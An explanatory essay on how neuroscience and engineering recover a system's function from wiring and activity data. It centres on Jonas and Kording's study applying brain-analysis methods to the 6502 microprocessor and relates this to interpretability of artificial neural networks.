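# Recovering function from low-level data: what neuroscience shows, and what carries over to artificial neural networks

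## What it means to recover function from low-level data

Bottom-up analysis is the attempt to find out what a system computes by studying its parts, their connections and their activity. Much of neuroscience works this way. Researchers trace the wiring of nervous systems, record the electrical signals of single cells, and damage or silence cells to see what an animal can no longer do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability do much the same to artificial neural networks, trying to explain a trained network by its internal representations and computations. Both groups assume that enough facts about the parts will show what the whole does.

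Suppose an engineer has an unlabelled machine of about 200 switches, a complete list of which switch connects to which, and a recording of every voltage inside it, and wants to know what the machine does. Sixteen wires lead in and nine lead out, and each carries either a high or a low voltage. Because the list is complete, the engineer can work out the outputs for every setting of the inputs and record them in a correct table of 65,536 rows. Someone who knows binary notation could summarize the whole table by saying that the machine adds two numbers between 0 and 255. But nothing in the wiring or the recordings marks the first eight wires as a number, so the engineer has to supply that interpretation.

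### Neurons, transistors and artificial units

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends its own. Its outgoing signal is usually a spike, a pulse of voltage that lasts about a thousandth of a second and travels down the cell's output fibre. The spike ends at a synapse, the junction where one neuron influences the next, usually by releasing a chemical. A human brain has around 86 billion neurons, each with inputs from about 10,000 others on average, according to *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena*. That makes roughly 10¹⁵ synapses. A connectome is a map of these connections in all or part of a nervous system.

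A transistor is an electrical switch with three terminals. The voltage at one terminal controls whether current can pass between the other two. A handful of transistors make a logic gate, a few gates make a circuit that adds two binary digits, and thousands of transistors make a simple processor. The list of a chip's transistors and their connections is its netlist, the counterpart of a connectome. The largest computing systems also have about 10¹⁵ transistors, as *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena* points out, and engineers understand them well enough to change their features at will. So the number of parts cannot be the only reason brains are hard to understand.

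An artificial unit is a small calculation, usually carried out in software. It multiplies each input by a number (the weight of that connection), adds the results, and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the network does its task, so no engineer chooses them one by one. Researchers can therefore read every value in an artificial network, as they can in a chip, but nobody drew up a design for the network, just as nobody did for the brain.

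### Marr's three levels

The most influential account of what a full answer would contain comes from David Marr, who studied vision at MIT. He began as a bottom-up theorist. In 1969 he published a theory of the cerebellum, a brain structure involved in movement, which proposed that each of its 15 million Purkinje cells could learn to recognise more than 200 patterns. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of his book *Vision* (1982), Marr found the theory disappointing even if it was right, because it would not help anyone program a mechanical arm.

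He concluded that an information-processing system needs explanation at three levels of description. The computational level states what problem the system solves and why that is the appropriate problem. The algorithmic level states how the system represents its inputs and outputs and what procedure turns one into the other. The implementation level states what physical parts carry the procedure out. Addition shows how the levels come apart:

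| | Person with a pencil | Abacus | Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Add two numbers | Add two numbers | Add two numbers |
| Representation and procedure | Decimal digits; add each column from the right and carry | One rod for each decimal place; slide beads, and swap ten on one rod for one on the next | Binary digits; add each column from the right and carry |
| Physical parts | Brain, hand, paper | Beads, rods, fingers | Transistors and wires |

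The "why" at the computational level is easy to overlook. Marr illustrates it with a cash register. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not change the bill, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and a refund should cancel a purchase. These conditions define addition, so they explain why the register adds rather than multiplies. Inspecting its wiring would not reveal them, because they are facts about shopping.

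Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled, because the hardware narrows the choice of procedure but doesn't determine it. Some philosophers went further and argued that psychology is autonomous, meaning that it can explain the mind without reference to the brain's details. Marr also ranked the levels. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, since feathers make sense only to someone who knows aerodynamics. He also remarked that anyone who recorded from single elements of an ordinary computer would be unlikely to discern what a given element was doing. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) effectively tested that remark on a real chip.

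Tomaso Poggio, who worked out this scheme with Marr, did not accept the ranking. Their 1977 paper, *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, described four "nearly independent" levels. Poggio's earlier work with Werner Reichardt on the fly's visual system had instead emphasized studying all the levels at once, because findings at a higher level help one ask the right questions at a lower one. In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, Poggio (2012) writes that this emphasis had almost disappeared by the time of *Vision*. He wanted to restore it and to add learning and evolution above Marr's three levels, because a description of how a system learns may be deeper and more useful than a description of what it has learned. His colleague Keith Nishihara objected that learning is not a further level, since it has a computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms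 of its own. Nishihara's view seems tidier, but Poggio's practical point about the value of describing how a system learns still holds.

Knowing what problem a system was trained to solve can help predict its behaviour, even when its internals are not understood. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an example. Developers first train language models to predict the next piece of a text, so the models should do better when the right answer is a common string, even on tasks where commonness is irrelevant. Researchers made this prediction without examining any weights. When they asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29.

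### Four standards of understanding

Marr's levels distinguish kinds of answer but don't provide a way to tell whether someone has found one. Researchers have used at least four tests for this, and the tests give conflicting results.

**Repair.** Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, imagined his fellow cell biologists faced with a broken transistor radio of about a hundred parts, knowing only that the box should play music. They would buy many identical working radios, open them, and sort the parts into families by shape and colour. Then they would remove parts one at a time. Somebody would find a wire whose loss silences the radio, and then learn that it leads to a long extendable metal object, which earns the name Most Important Component. A student elsewhere would find that some radios do without this and need a graphite object instead. A third researcher would find a switch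 that settles which of the two a radio needs. (An engineer would probably recognise two aerials and a band selector.)

The biologists end up with an accurate catalogue of all the parts, all the connections and the effect of removing each part. If a part that is red in working radios is black and burnt in this one, replacing it will probably fix the radio. If a tunable part is set wrong, the catalogue does not help, because neither the part's appearance nor its connections show its setting. A repairman can fix this fault because a circuit diagram gives the value of each component in a standard notation, and because he can recognize familiar modules in it, such as an amplifier. Lazebnik's own radio stayed broken, partly because its diagram was missing.

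Repair is a strict test of understanding when a part is mistuned but a lax one when a part is burnt out, because anyone with a working copy could replace the burnt part without knowing what it does.

Someone who understands a system should be able to predict how it will respond to new inputs and to changes in its internals. Success at the first does not guarantee success at the second. In *From Prediction to Understanding*, Serre and Pavlick (2025) discuss a network trained on large-scale recordings of the mouse visual cortex. It predicts responses to new kinds of stimuli and in new animals, and its weights even carry information about cell types and connectivity, but it does not reveal the circuit mechanisms by which the cortex computes. Serre and Pavlick compare it to Ptolemy's epicycles, which gave accurate planetary positions from a false theory. A cleaner example in the same article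 involves models trained on simulated orbits. These models predicted the orbits accurately but failed on related physics tasks, even though the orbits followed Newton's simple law.

Jonas and Kording describe a standard by which we understand a brain region when we can specify its inputs, its outputs and the transformation between them accurately enough to replace it with a synthetic part. Cochlear and retinal implants are attempts at this. But a part that reproduces the original's inputs and outputs captures what the original computes and may miss how it does so. For example, a memory chip storing the 65,536 rows of the engineer's table could replace the adding machine, but it would look up each sum instead of adding.

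**A short, faithful description.** Daniel Wilkenfeld's account, described in *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is one of several that treat understanding as a kind of compression. On his account, someone who understands a thing better can generate more information about it from less stored information. Faithfulness is harder to define. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) calls for further experiments to confirm the short description. Gurushankar and Grover (2021) state the requirement exactly in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*.

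In one formal definition of reverse engineering, a system is a network of nodes, each of which computes some function of the values it receives at every time step. An intervention changes the function at one node at one time step. A researcher who claims to have reverse engineered the system must provide a program of at most *M* bits. Given a desired behaviour, the program must return the smallest set of interventions that would produce it, or report that there is no solution if no set of at most *L* interventions would work. It may test at most *Q* sets of interventions on the system. The limit *M* prevents a researcher from merely storing a simulation or a table of results, and requiring the smallest set prevents them from replacing the system with a different one.

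One of their toy cases passes the test. A message runs down the diagonal of an *N* × *N* grid of nodes, and the goal is to make it come out at row *i*, column *j*. This requires altering the |*i* − *j*| nodes that link the chosen spot to the diagonal. A program that specifies this change needs only a short fixed instruction and two coordinates, so its length grows as log *N*. For a grid of a million nodes, the coordinates take 20 bits.

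Gurushankar and Grover also prove that no algorithm can deliver such a program for every possible system. The proof needs nodes that can hold infinitely many different values, and it concerns a method that must never fail, so it leaves open whether someone can reverse engineer a particular chip or worm. They also describe a more serious practical problem with the brain's reward network, a set of regions that plays a part in addiction and depression. Researchers may know that one group of cells raises a downstream signal and another lowers it, but not whether the signal is the difference of the two activities or their ratio. In the example Gurushankar and Grover construct, one intervention is enough if it is the difference, while two may be necessary if it is the ratio, so a diagram with arrows marked only "raises" and "lowers" cannot show a surgeon how many are needed.

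### One simulation, four verdicts

Suppose we copy the adding machine's wiring list into a computer and simulate every switch. The simulation predicts the machine's output perfectly for any input, and deleting a switch from it shows what the real machine would do without that switch. With suitable connectors, it could also replace the machine. For repair, it offers only trial and error, with 200 candidates to try if the fault involves one switch and about 1.3 million combinations if it involves three. It fails as a short description because it is as long as the machine's parts list.

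By contrast, the description "it adds two numbers" is short and predicts every output of the intact machine, but it doesn't show which switch to replace when the answers are wrong.

Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, favour a short description over a full simulation as the test of understanding. They write that they would be reluctant to say they understood a circuit if they could predict its behaviour only by simulating it in full detail. They take their benchmark from the physicist Richard Feynman, who held that we understand a theory when we can say something about the solutions of its equations without solving them. Engineers, for example, can say a good deal about how a fluid will flow without computing every case. In neuroscience the equivalent would be a series of simpler and simpler models that still predict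 behaviour, and building it would show which biological details matter. That is a reasonable ideal, but simulation is still useful, because a simulation that can answer every "what if" question is an excellent place to look for the simpler models.

### What might be missing

When researchers have a great deal of low-level data but still cannot say what a system does, do they need more data, better analysis, or a prior idea of what to look for?

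The argument for collecting more data starts from how few neurons neuroscientists can record at once. Gao and Ganguli calculated that if the number of simultaneously recorded neurons kept doubling about every 7.4 years, it would take more than a century to reach the million to billion neurons typical of the mammalian circuits behind complex behaviour. In their theory, however, the number of neurons one must record grows only with the logarithm of the task's complexity, so recording more cells during the same simple task adds little, while recording during richer tasks adds more. They also pointed out that researchers in 2015 could not explain how artificial neural networks worked, even though they knew every connection and signal, the learning rule and the whole training history. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports real successes since then in explaining particular behaviours,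 but describes the field as still far from its goal of explaining everything these models do.

If analysis is the bottleneck, researchers need something like the notation that Lazebnik wanted for biology, or clear rules about what they can conclude from each kind of measurement. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues for such rules and looks for them in neuroscience, which has faced the same problem for decades.

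The adding machine example supports starting with an idea of what the system does. Jonas and Kording's argument does too. They observe that testing the right structure would be fairly easy if scientists had a way of hypothesising it. They suggest that someone who understood binary encoding well and could control the inputs to one small region of a chip might be able to find an adder there. But they caution that if the brain is not simple, guessing and testing may never arrive at the right model.

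The question itself could be wrong if scientists have the wrong picture of how such systems divide into parts. Schierwagen (2018), in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, notes that when brain models disappoint, researchers usually blame the parameters, the scale or the computing power, and seldom consider that they "are missing something fundamental and unimagined". He suggests that the mistake may be to assume that each sub-function sits in its own part and that the parts behave the same in isolation as they do together. In a brain, one function may involve many parts, each of which may also serve other functions.

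The other is that no short description exists. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) contrasts noughts and crosses with Go. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough never to lose. Nobody has found a comparably short recipe for Go, and a network that plays Go well may be complicated because the game is. Lillicrap and Kording advise studying how brains and networks learn, since the learning rules fit on a few pages. This is good advice for anyone who wants to build such a system, but less useful to someone who needs to know what a particular trained network or injured brain is doing now.

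Because nobody knows for certain how brains work, distinguishing between these explanations takes a known-answer test, in which researchers try a method on a system they already understand. If data were the bottleneck, standard methods should be able to recover the design of a machine that engineers understand when given complete data on it. If the methods fail even then, the problem is the analysis or the lack of a hypothesis, and more recording will not fix it.

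## The microprocessor study: neuroscience methods applied to a known chip

In 2017 Jonas and Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on a system whose workings were already known. They simulated a 1970s microprocessor, which engineers understand down to the last transistor, and analysed its activity as they would have analysed a brain's. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, on the project's web page, Jonas explains that they turned to a chip because scientists cannot tell whether an analysis method is useful without the right data, or whether the data are useful without a method they trust.

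### The chip and its wiring list

The MOS 6502 came out in 1975. It ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical version with fewer pins, the 6507, ran the Atari 2600 games console. The chip has 3,510 transistors that switch on and off, and Jonas and Kording studied only these. Another 1,018 act as pull-ups, each holding a wire at a high voltage until a switching transistor connects it to ground.

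Greg James, Barry Silverman and Brian Silverman, working as the Visual6502 project, recovered the wiring from the chip itself. They dissolved the casings of several chips in hot sulphuric acid. According to *Photos of MOS 6502D*, in the summer of 2009 they photographed the surface of a chip, stripped off its upper layers, photographed the silicon beneath and aligned the two pictures. This took 72 microscope images totalling 342 million pixels. In *Visualizing a classic CPU in action*, they describe tracing each layer as polygons and converting the tracing into a network of wires and transistors.

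The result is a netlist. NESdev Wiki's *The ChipSim Simulator* gives a sample entry for a transistor named t1, which joins wires 657 and 349 when wire 1608 turns it on. A list of such entries and a simple simulator are enough to reproduce the chip, because every transistor responds to its inputs in the same known way. James (2014), in *Sim2600*, reports that others loaded the data into a reprogrammable chip and plugged it into the processor's socket in Atari and Commodore machines, which then ran normally. So if understanding a part means being able to replace it with a synthetic one, the netlist met that standard before Jonas and Kording began.

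### What an engineer knows

The processor repeats a short cycle. It fetches the next instruction from memory as a number, and a circuit called the decoder turns that number into signals on control wires. These signals switch other parts of the chip on or off. The chip holds the numbers it is working on in registers, which are small stores of eight binary digits each. The main register is the accumulator, and others include X, Y and S. The arithmetic logic unit adds, subtracts and compares. A few status bits record facts about the last result, such as whether it was zero. A clock signal with two alternating phases synchronizes the chip's operations, and a read-write wire sets whether the chip is reading from memory or writing to it.

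When a program adds a bonus to a player's score, the chip fetches an instruction to load the old score into the accumulator, then one to add the bonus, then one to store the total. For the add instruction, the decoder's signals route the accumulator's value and the bonus into the arithmetic unit and send the sum back to the accumulator. An engineer can explain the addition at any level, from the arithmetic unit through its adders and gates down to single transistors, and can say how each level follows from the one below.

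Jonas and Kording judged their analyses against this layered account. A successful analysis would help identify the modules and show what each does with its inputs.

### Three games as behaviours

The study used three Atari games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours, the equivalent of what an animal does while a neuroscientist records from it. The simulator also came with *Asteroids*, but that game drew nothing on the screen. James explains that it waits for someone to press the console's reset switch, and the simulation had no way to press it.

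The simulation had no joystick, so nobody played the games. It was also far too slow for play, running at about 1,000 clock cycles a second against more than a million in the real console. It produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data for every second it ran. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds of each game, or more than 250 frames, but they describe what they captured as only the chip booting. So for much of the study, the "behaviour" is a program setting itself up and drawing its opening pictures.

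Transistors don't send spikes as neurons do, so Jonas and Kording counted a spike each time a transistor went from off to on.

### Sorting transistors by their wiring

The wiring analysis came from an earlier paper. Jonas and Kording (2015), in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics*, assumed that every cell belongs to a hidden type, and that the chance of a connection between two cells depends only on their types and the distance *d* between them. In the basic version that chance is

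p(d) = p_min + (p_max − p_min) / (1 + e^((d − μ)/λ))

μ is the distance at which the chance has fallen halfway from its highest value to its lowest, and λ sets how gradual the fall is. These values can differ for each pair of types. The computer searches for the number of groups, and the grouping of cells, that best account for the connections. Its groups for 950 cells from a mouse retina largely matched the broad classes anatomists use, but it missed many of their 71 finer types.

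Jonas and Kording picked out by eye a region of the chip containing the X, Y and S registers. They could not tell from the photographs which of a transistor's two switched terminals was the source of current and which was the drain, so they made six tables of connections, one for each ordered pair of a transistor's three terminals, and fitted all six at once.

The groups made sense to an engineer. One consisted of clocked transistors, which hold a stored digit. Two others consisted mostly of parts of inverters, circuits that turn a high voltage into a low one and vice versa. Another controlled when the registers put numbers on a shared set of wires or took them off, and another controlled the arithmetic unit.

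The 2015 paper presents this result as a success because the method had found types "recognizable to computer architects". The 2017 paper calls the same result "superficially impressive" but nowhere near an explanation of how the processor works. Both judgements seem fair. The method found real regularities in how engineers had wired the registers, but Jonas and Kording needed the chip's schematics to learn what each group was for. Without the schematics, they would have had five unlabelled groups. Calling the groups cell types can also mislead, because all 3,510 transistors are physically of one kind and differ only in how the designers connected them.

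They applied the method only to this region, not to the wiring of the whole chip. They also point out that the simulation and the study could not have been done without the complete wiring.

### Breaking one transistor at a time

Next they damaged each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still started.

| Effect of the damage | Transistors | Share of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| No game affected | 1,565 | 45% |
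| One game fails | 186 | 5% |
| Two games fail | 200 | 6% |
| All three games fail | 1,560 | 44% |

The printed counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors on the chip, so one of them must be slightly off. This doesn't affect the result.

The 186 transistors whose removal stopped only one of the three games are not specialised for that game. Transistors form adders and other general-purpose circuits, and the designers finished the chip years before anyone wrote the games. Jonas and Kording are joking when they suggest that these could be "Donkey Kong transistors", but a researcher who found a brain cell whose loss abolished one behaviour and spared two others might well conclude that the cell was for that behaviour. The most likely explanation for the transistor results is that one game's opening code happens to use an instruction that the other two use later or not at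 all. If so, the results reflect a difference between the three programs rather than specialised parts of the chip.

Jonas and Kording "lesioned" a transistor by forcing it on, and this choice affects their numbers. In this kind of circuit, a transistor stuck on may hold a wire at ground, while one stuck off would leave that wire high when it should go low. They report only the effects of forcing transistors on. The closest parallel in a brain would be a cell that never stops firing, and a dead cell might do different damage.

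A game passed if the chip drew its first frame. James notes that the first visible pixels often appear after about 10,000 half-cycles of the clock (5,000 full cycles, or between 700 and 2,500 instructions), by which time the program has cleared some memory and sent a few synchronising signals to the television. A transistor needed only for reading a joystick or keeping score would therefore be counted among the 1,565 with no effect. The same is true of circuits that no Atari game can use, such as those that respond to external interrupt signals, because the 6507 keeps those inputs permanently inactive.

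The experiment identified the transistors the chip needs to start a game. But Jonas told Science News, in *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, that there is an "incredibly vast" gulf between knowing that a broken transistor stops a game and knowing how that transistor contributes to the computation.

### Tuning to brightness

Neuroscientists often describe a cell by its tuning curve. In the visual system, for example, they show an animal lines at various angles and plot how fast the cell fires at each one. Jonas and Kording made tuning curves for transistors, using the brightness of the pixels on the screen. For every pixel drawn, they counted how often each transistor had switched on in the previous 100 time steps, and averaged the counts for each level of brightness. They used *Space Invaders*, which spread its pixels most evenly over the few brightness levels the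 games produce.

A small number of transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. Some had a single preferred brightness and others had more complicated tuning curves, as cells in the visual cortex do. The paper shows five examples, and Jonas and Kording know from the chip's design that none of them is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness.

Jonas and Kording suggest that the transistors' tuning to pixel brightness probably reflects differences between stages of the game. Suppose a program runs one loop of instructions while the television draws black sky and another while it draws a row of bright aliens. Any transistor that switches more often in the second loop will appear tuned to bright pixels, whatever its function. Recordings from brains have the same ambiguity, because a cell could show a similar tuning curve whether it computes a quantity, supplies something to the computation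 or receives the result.

The tuning curves were accurate descriptions of what happened. Inferring function from them would be a mistake, but a researcher could not have recognized this from the curves alone.

### Pairs and groups

Neuroscientists also ask whether cells act together. Jonas and Kording recorded 64 transistors, chosen at random from those with roughly average activity, for the first 100 milliseconds of *Space Invaders*. At each moment they noted which of the 64 had switched on, a pattern neuroscientists call a spike word.

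The transistors did not switch independently, even though most pairs showed almost no correlation. Shuffling the data to simulate independent switching gave a badly wrong prediction of how many transistors would switch on together.

A made-up example shows how both can hold. Suppose each of the 64 transistors switches on in 1% of moments, independently of the others. Any ten of them would switch on at the same moment about once in a billion moments. Suppose a control wire also switches on one particular group of ten, once in every 10,000 moments. The correlation between any two transistors in the group is only about 0.01, which is easy to overlook, but ten transistors switch on together about 100,000 times as often as they would without the wire.

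Researchers had found the same combination of weakly correlated pairs and strongly coordinated groups in recordings of neurons, and many expected it to reveal how neurons interact. The interactions in the chip are very simple. Transistors switch other transistors through wires. The statistics show that the transistors are coordinated, but not which wires coordinate them or what the coordination is for.

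### Averages over regions

Many brain recordings pick up the combined activity of large numbers of cells near an electrode, a signal called the local field potential. To imitate it, Jonas and Kording averaged the switching of transistors around several points on the chip, giving closer transistors more weight. The weighting fell off over about half a millimetre, on a chip a few millimetres across. They then smoothed the result and measured its strength at each frequency.

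The signals looked like brain signals. Their power fell with frequency roughly as a power law, in proportion to 1/f^α for some constant α. Some neuroscientists take this pattern as a strong sign that a brain keeps itself near a critical point between orderly and disorderly activity. Different regions of the chip also had different rhythms, which in a brain might suggest separate channels of communication.

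Nothing in the processor's design corresponds to either idea. A looping program makes parts of the chip switch at regular intervals, so the rhythms are real, but they are by-products of whatever code is running. Jonas and Kording had expected sharper peaks from a machine with a clock. Their result weakens any argument that infers criticality from a power law alone, because the chip shows a power law and, as far as anyone knows, is not critical. It doesn't show that brain rhythms are also by-products.

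### Granger causality

Neuroscientists would like to know which region influences which, and when they can only record, they often turn to Granger causality. The method compares two forecasts. The first predicts signal Y from its own past:

Y_t = a₁Y_(t−1) + … + a_pY_(t−p) + e_t

The second also uses the past of another signal, X:

Y_t = b₁Y_(t−1) + … + b_pY_(t−p) + c₁X_(t−1) + … + c_pX_(t−p) + u_t

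The errors of the two forecasts are e_t and u_t, respectively. If the second forecast is better, X "Granger-causes" Y. A common measure of the strength is ln(var(e)/var(u)), which is zero when X's past doesn't help and about 0.69 when it halves the variance of the error. Despite its name, the method measures prediction, so a rooster that crows before dawn can "Granger-cause" the sunrise.

Jonas and Kording used a version that includes the past of the other recorded regions in both forecasts, so it counts only the improvement that X adds beyond those regions. They applied it to averages from five places on the chip: two in the decoder, and the others in the status bits, the registers and the accumulator. The forecasts looked back 20 steps.

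The analysis found that the decoder influenced the status bits and the registers, and that the registers influenced the accumulator, which agrees with the engineer's account. Two other findings were wrong. In *Donkey Kong*, the analysis linked the two parts of the decoder, which work independently. In *Pitfall*, it showed no influence of the accumulator on the registers, although the chip has instructions that copy the accumulator into them.

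Both errors have likely explanations. The two parts of the decoder respond to the same incoming instruction, so activity in one can help predict activity in the other. The analysis could not correct for this because its five signals did not include the instructions arriving from memory. The missing link probably went undetected because a program that rarely copies the accumulator into a register leaves little trace of that connection in a recording. Any method that relies only on recorded activity will miss connections that are idle during the recording.

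In a public question session, *PLOS Science Wednesday* (2017), Kording said that the statisticians who develop such methods know they don't measure causes, but that every experimentalist he had discussed them with wanted to interpret the results causally. The chip study provides some numbers that bear on this concern. Even so, this analysis came closer than the others to the engineer's block diagram, partly because Jonas and Kording placed each recording within a known functional circuit. Without the diagram, they would have had to guess where one module ended and the next began.

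### Six components for the whole chip

The last analysis used all 3,510 transistors at once. A plot of their activity showed that some transistors were busy, some were quiet and each game had its own periodic pattern, but the plot was too complicated to interpret by eye. Neuroscientists with recordings of this size usually look for a few underlying patterns that account for most of the activity.

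Jonas and Kording used non-negative matrix factorization. Put the recording in a table X with a row for each moment and a column for each transistor. The method looks for two much smaller tables, W and H, whose product is as close as possible to X:

minimize ‖X − WH‖², with no negative entries in W or H

Each row of H is a component, a fixed pattern showing how strongly each transistor takes part. Each column of W shows how active one component is from moment to moment. Because no entries are negative, components can only add to each other, which often makes them easier to interpret. Here X covered 100,000 time steps of *Space Invaders* and had 351 million entries. With six components, W and H together have about 621,000.

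They then compared the six components with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One component followed the clock, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third followed the read-write signal. So the method recovered three important signals from raw activity without any prior information about them.

Jonas and Kording found these hints after the fact, though. They chose six components by hand because that number gave the most interpretable results. Comparing six components with 25 known signals gives 150 possible matches, and they displayed the clearest ones. They also needed the list of known signals to name the components.

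The method minimizes the error in reconstructing the transistors' switching, so it favors signals that account for a lot of that switching. The clock affects transistors all over the chip, so a component that follows it greatly reduces the error. The carry digit in an addition is central to the arithmetic, but it affects only a few transistors, and only occasionally, so a component that followed it would hardly reduce the error. In the 2016 preprint of the study, Jonas and Kording added that the signals they had recovered were so widespread that much cruder recordings could probably have revealed them.

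They list other reasons the method found so little. Booting three games puts the chip through only a narrow range of states. The method adds patterns together, but a transistor's effect often depends on other transistors. It also produces a flat list of components from a chip whose functions are nested inside each other.

### The results side by side

| Analysis | Right | Wrong or misleading | True but uninformative |
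|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring clusters, register region | Separated clocked, inverter and control transistors | Groups resemble cell types, but the transistors are physically alike | The groups form regular rows and columns |
| Single-transistor lesions | Which transistors the chip needs to draw a first frame | 186 transistors look specific to one game | 1,560 transistors are vital to all three |
| Tuning curves | None | Some transistors appear to encode brightness | Switching rates vary with brightness |
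| Spike words | Groups of transistors are coordinated | Pairs look independent | The pattern resembles that in neurons |
| Regional averages | None | A power law suggests criticality | Regions have different rhythms |
| Granger causality | Decoder to status bits and registers; registers to accumulator | Linked the two parts of the decoder; missed accumulator to registers | Activity in one region helps to predict another |
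| Factorization into six components | Both clock phases and the read-write signal | None reported | These signals are present almost everywhere on the chip |

The first column lists correct findings, which came from several kinds of data. But none of the seven analyses identified the cycle of fetching, decoding and executing instructions, or located an adder.

### What Jonas and Kording concluded

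Jonas and Kording mainly conclude that the methods revealed interesting structure but did not "meaningfully describe the hierarchy of information processing in the microprocessor". They infer that current analyses may fall short of explaining nervous systems however much data there is. Their strongest statement is that unlimited data is "in no way sufficient to allow a real understanding of the brain". They say that they tested a naive use of these methods, and in the paper's closing sentence they blame neuroscientists' current approaches, leaving open that neuroscientists could understand a processor by other means.

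Jonas and Kording are less sure how far the result applies to brains. They list differences, such as the brain's analogue signals and far greater parallelism, and advise scepticism about generalizing from the chip to brains. But they also argue that there is little reason to expect the methods to work better on a brain. When Jonas presented the work at a workshop, the audience split, and some listeners accused him of attacking a straw man.

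Some later accounts claim more than Jonas and Kording's paper does. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) opens with the study and states that the complete wiring and the standard analyses failed to recover the chip's instruction set. Jonas and Kording never ran an analysis designed to produce an instruction set, and they searched for structure in the wiring only around three registers. *The Giant Hippocampus* also faults Granger causality for not recovering the functional blocks, but Jonas and Kording had used those blocks to decide where to record. It concludes that the study lacked a theory of which structures do what. Jonas and Kording agree that a theory is the most obvious thing that would have helped, but they also ask for better experiments and analysis.

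Jonas and Kording did not argue against collecting data. Jonas told Science News that the danger is gathering big datasets with no testable theory to guide the work, and in the 2017 question session he said neuroscience still needs much better recording technology.

The slides for a talk on the study, *What kinds of algorithms would it take for a neuroscientist to understand a microprocessor?*, also list possible fixes for the individual methods. Lesions might work if the experimenter ran chosen instructions instead of a whole game. Tuning curves might work if the experimenter ran many programs and related each transistor's activity to the instructions. The wiring analysis needs to look for structure within structure, and factorization needs more data from far more varied states. The slides list "No idea!" as the fix for the regional averages and Granger causality.

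## How engineers recover function from a chip's wiring, and what that says about the study

Hardware security engineers often have to work out what a chip does from its netlist alone, for example when they suspect that a factory added a malicious circuit or that a competitor copied a design. They start with the same kind of wiring data as Jonas and Kording, and they can usually identify many of the parts.

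Engineers first work out which transistors form logic gates. On a chip like the 6502, if two switching transistors are connected in series between a pulled-up wire and ground, the wire goes low only when both are on, and the pair forms a NAND gate. If they are connected in parallel, either one can pull the wire low, and they form a NOR gate. The engineers end up with a long list of gates and flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit).

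### Finding an adder

Suppose five of the gates on the list form a one-bit adder, though nothing marks them as a group. Three wires lead in and two lead out. A program works out both outputs for every setting of the inputs:

| A | B | C | Output 1 (sum) | Output 2 (carry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
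| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The words in brackets come from the engineer's library of known functions. The program compares each output column with the columns in the library, and the two outputs match the sum and the carry of an adder. Eight rows allow 256 possible columns, and only one of them is the carry column. Swapping the input wires changes neither column, so the engineer doesn't need to know which wire brings in the carry. The arrangement of the gates doesn't matter either, because an adder built entirely from NAND gates has the same table.

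One matching column would be weak evidence of an adder, since the carry column also describes a majority vote among three signals. Finding the sum column on the same three wires makes an adder much more likely. Eight such groups in a row, each passing its carry to the next, leave little doubt that the circuit adds.

### Breaking one gate in the adder

The lesion approach can also be applied to the same circuit. In a common design, the first gate outputs 1 if A and B differ, and the second combines that result with C to give the sum. The third outputs 1 if A and B are both 1, and the fourth outputs 1 if A and B differ and C is 1. The fifth outputs a carry if either the third or the fourth gate is on.

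If the fourth gate breaks and always outputs 0, the adder still gives the right sum in every row, but it loses the carry in two of them, 0-1-1 and 1-0-1. If this adder handles the second-lowest digit of a number, the chip will still compute 1 + 1 = 2 and 3 + 3 = 6 correctly, but it will give 0 for 3 + 1. Only about one in eight additions of random numbers will go wrong.

Whether a game boots therefore depends on whether its opening code performs one of those additions and uses the result for something important. If *Pitfall* does and the other two games don't, the gate will seem specific to *Pitfall*, and nobody could infer from the three yes-or-no results that it is involved in carrying.

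The same damage is informative when the experimenter controls the inputs. Testing all eight input combinations before and after the break would show that the gate matters only when a carry arrives and exactly one of A and B is 1. Lesions can therefore reveal what a gate does, but not when the inputs come from a booting game and the only measurement is the first frame.

### From one adder to a whole chip

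In a real netlist, nobody knows in advance which gates belong together. Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues (2013), in *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses*, solved this by trying every small group. For each gate, their program lists all the sets of up to six wires whose values determine that gate's output, typically 15 to 35 sets. It then looks up each set's truth table, which has at most 64 rows, in the library.

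The program then joins matching slices into larger circuits when one slice's output feeds the next, as in an adder, or when the slices share a control wire. In one test design, a unit for arithmetic on decimal fractions, it found 37 adders and subtractors this way. It also uses an adder's inputs to identify which wires carry the digits of a single number. It follows those groups of wires through the chip to find other such groups, then compares the circuitry between them with reference designs for operations such as subtracting and shifting.

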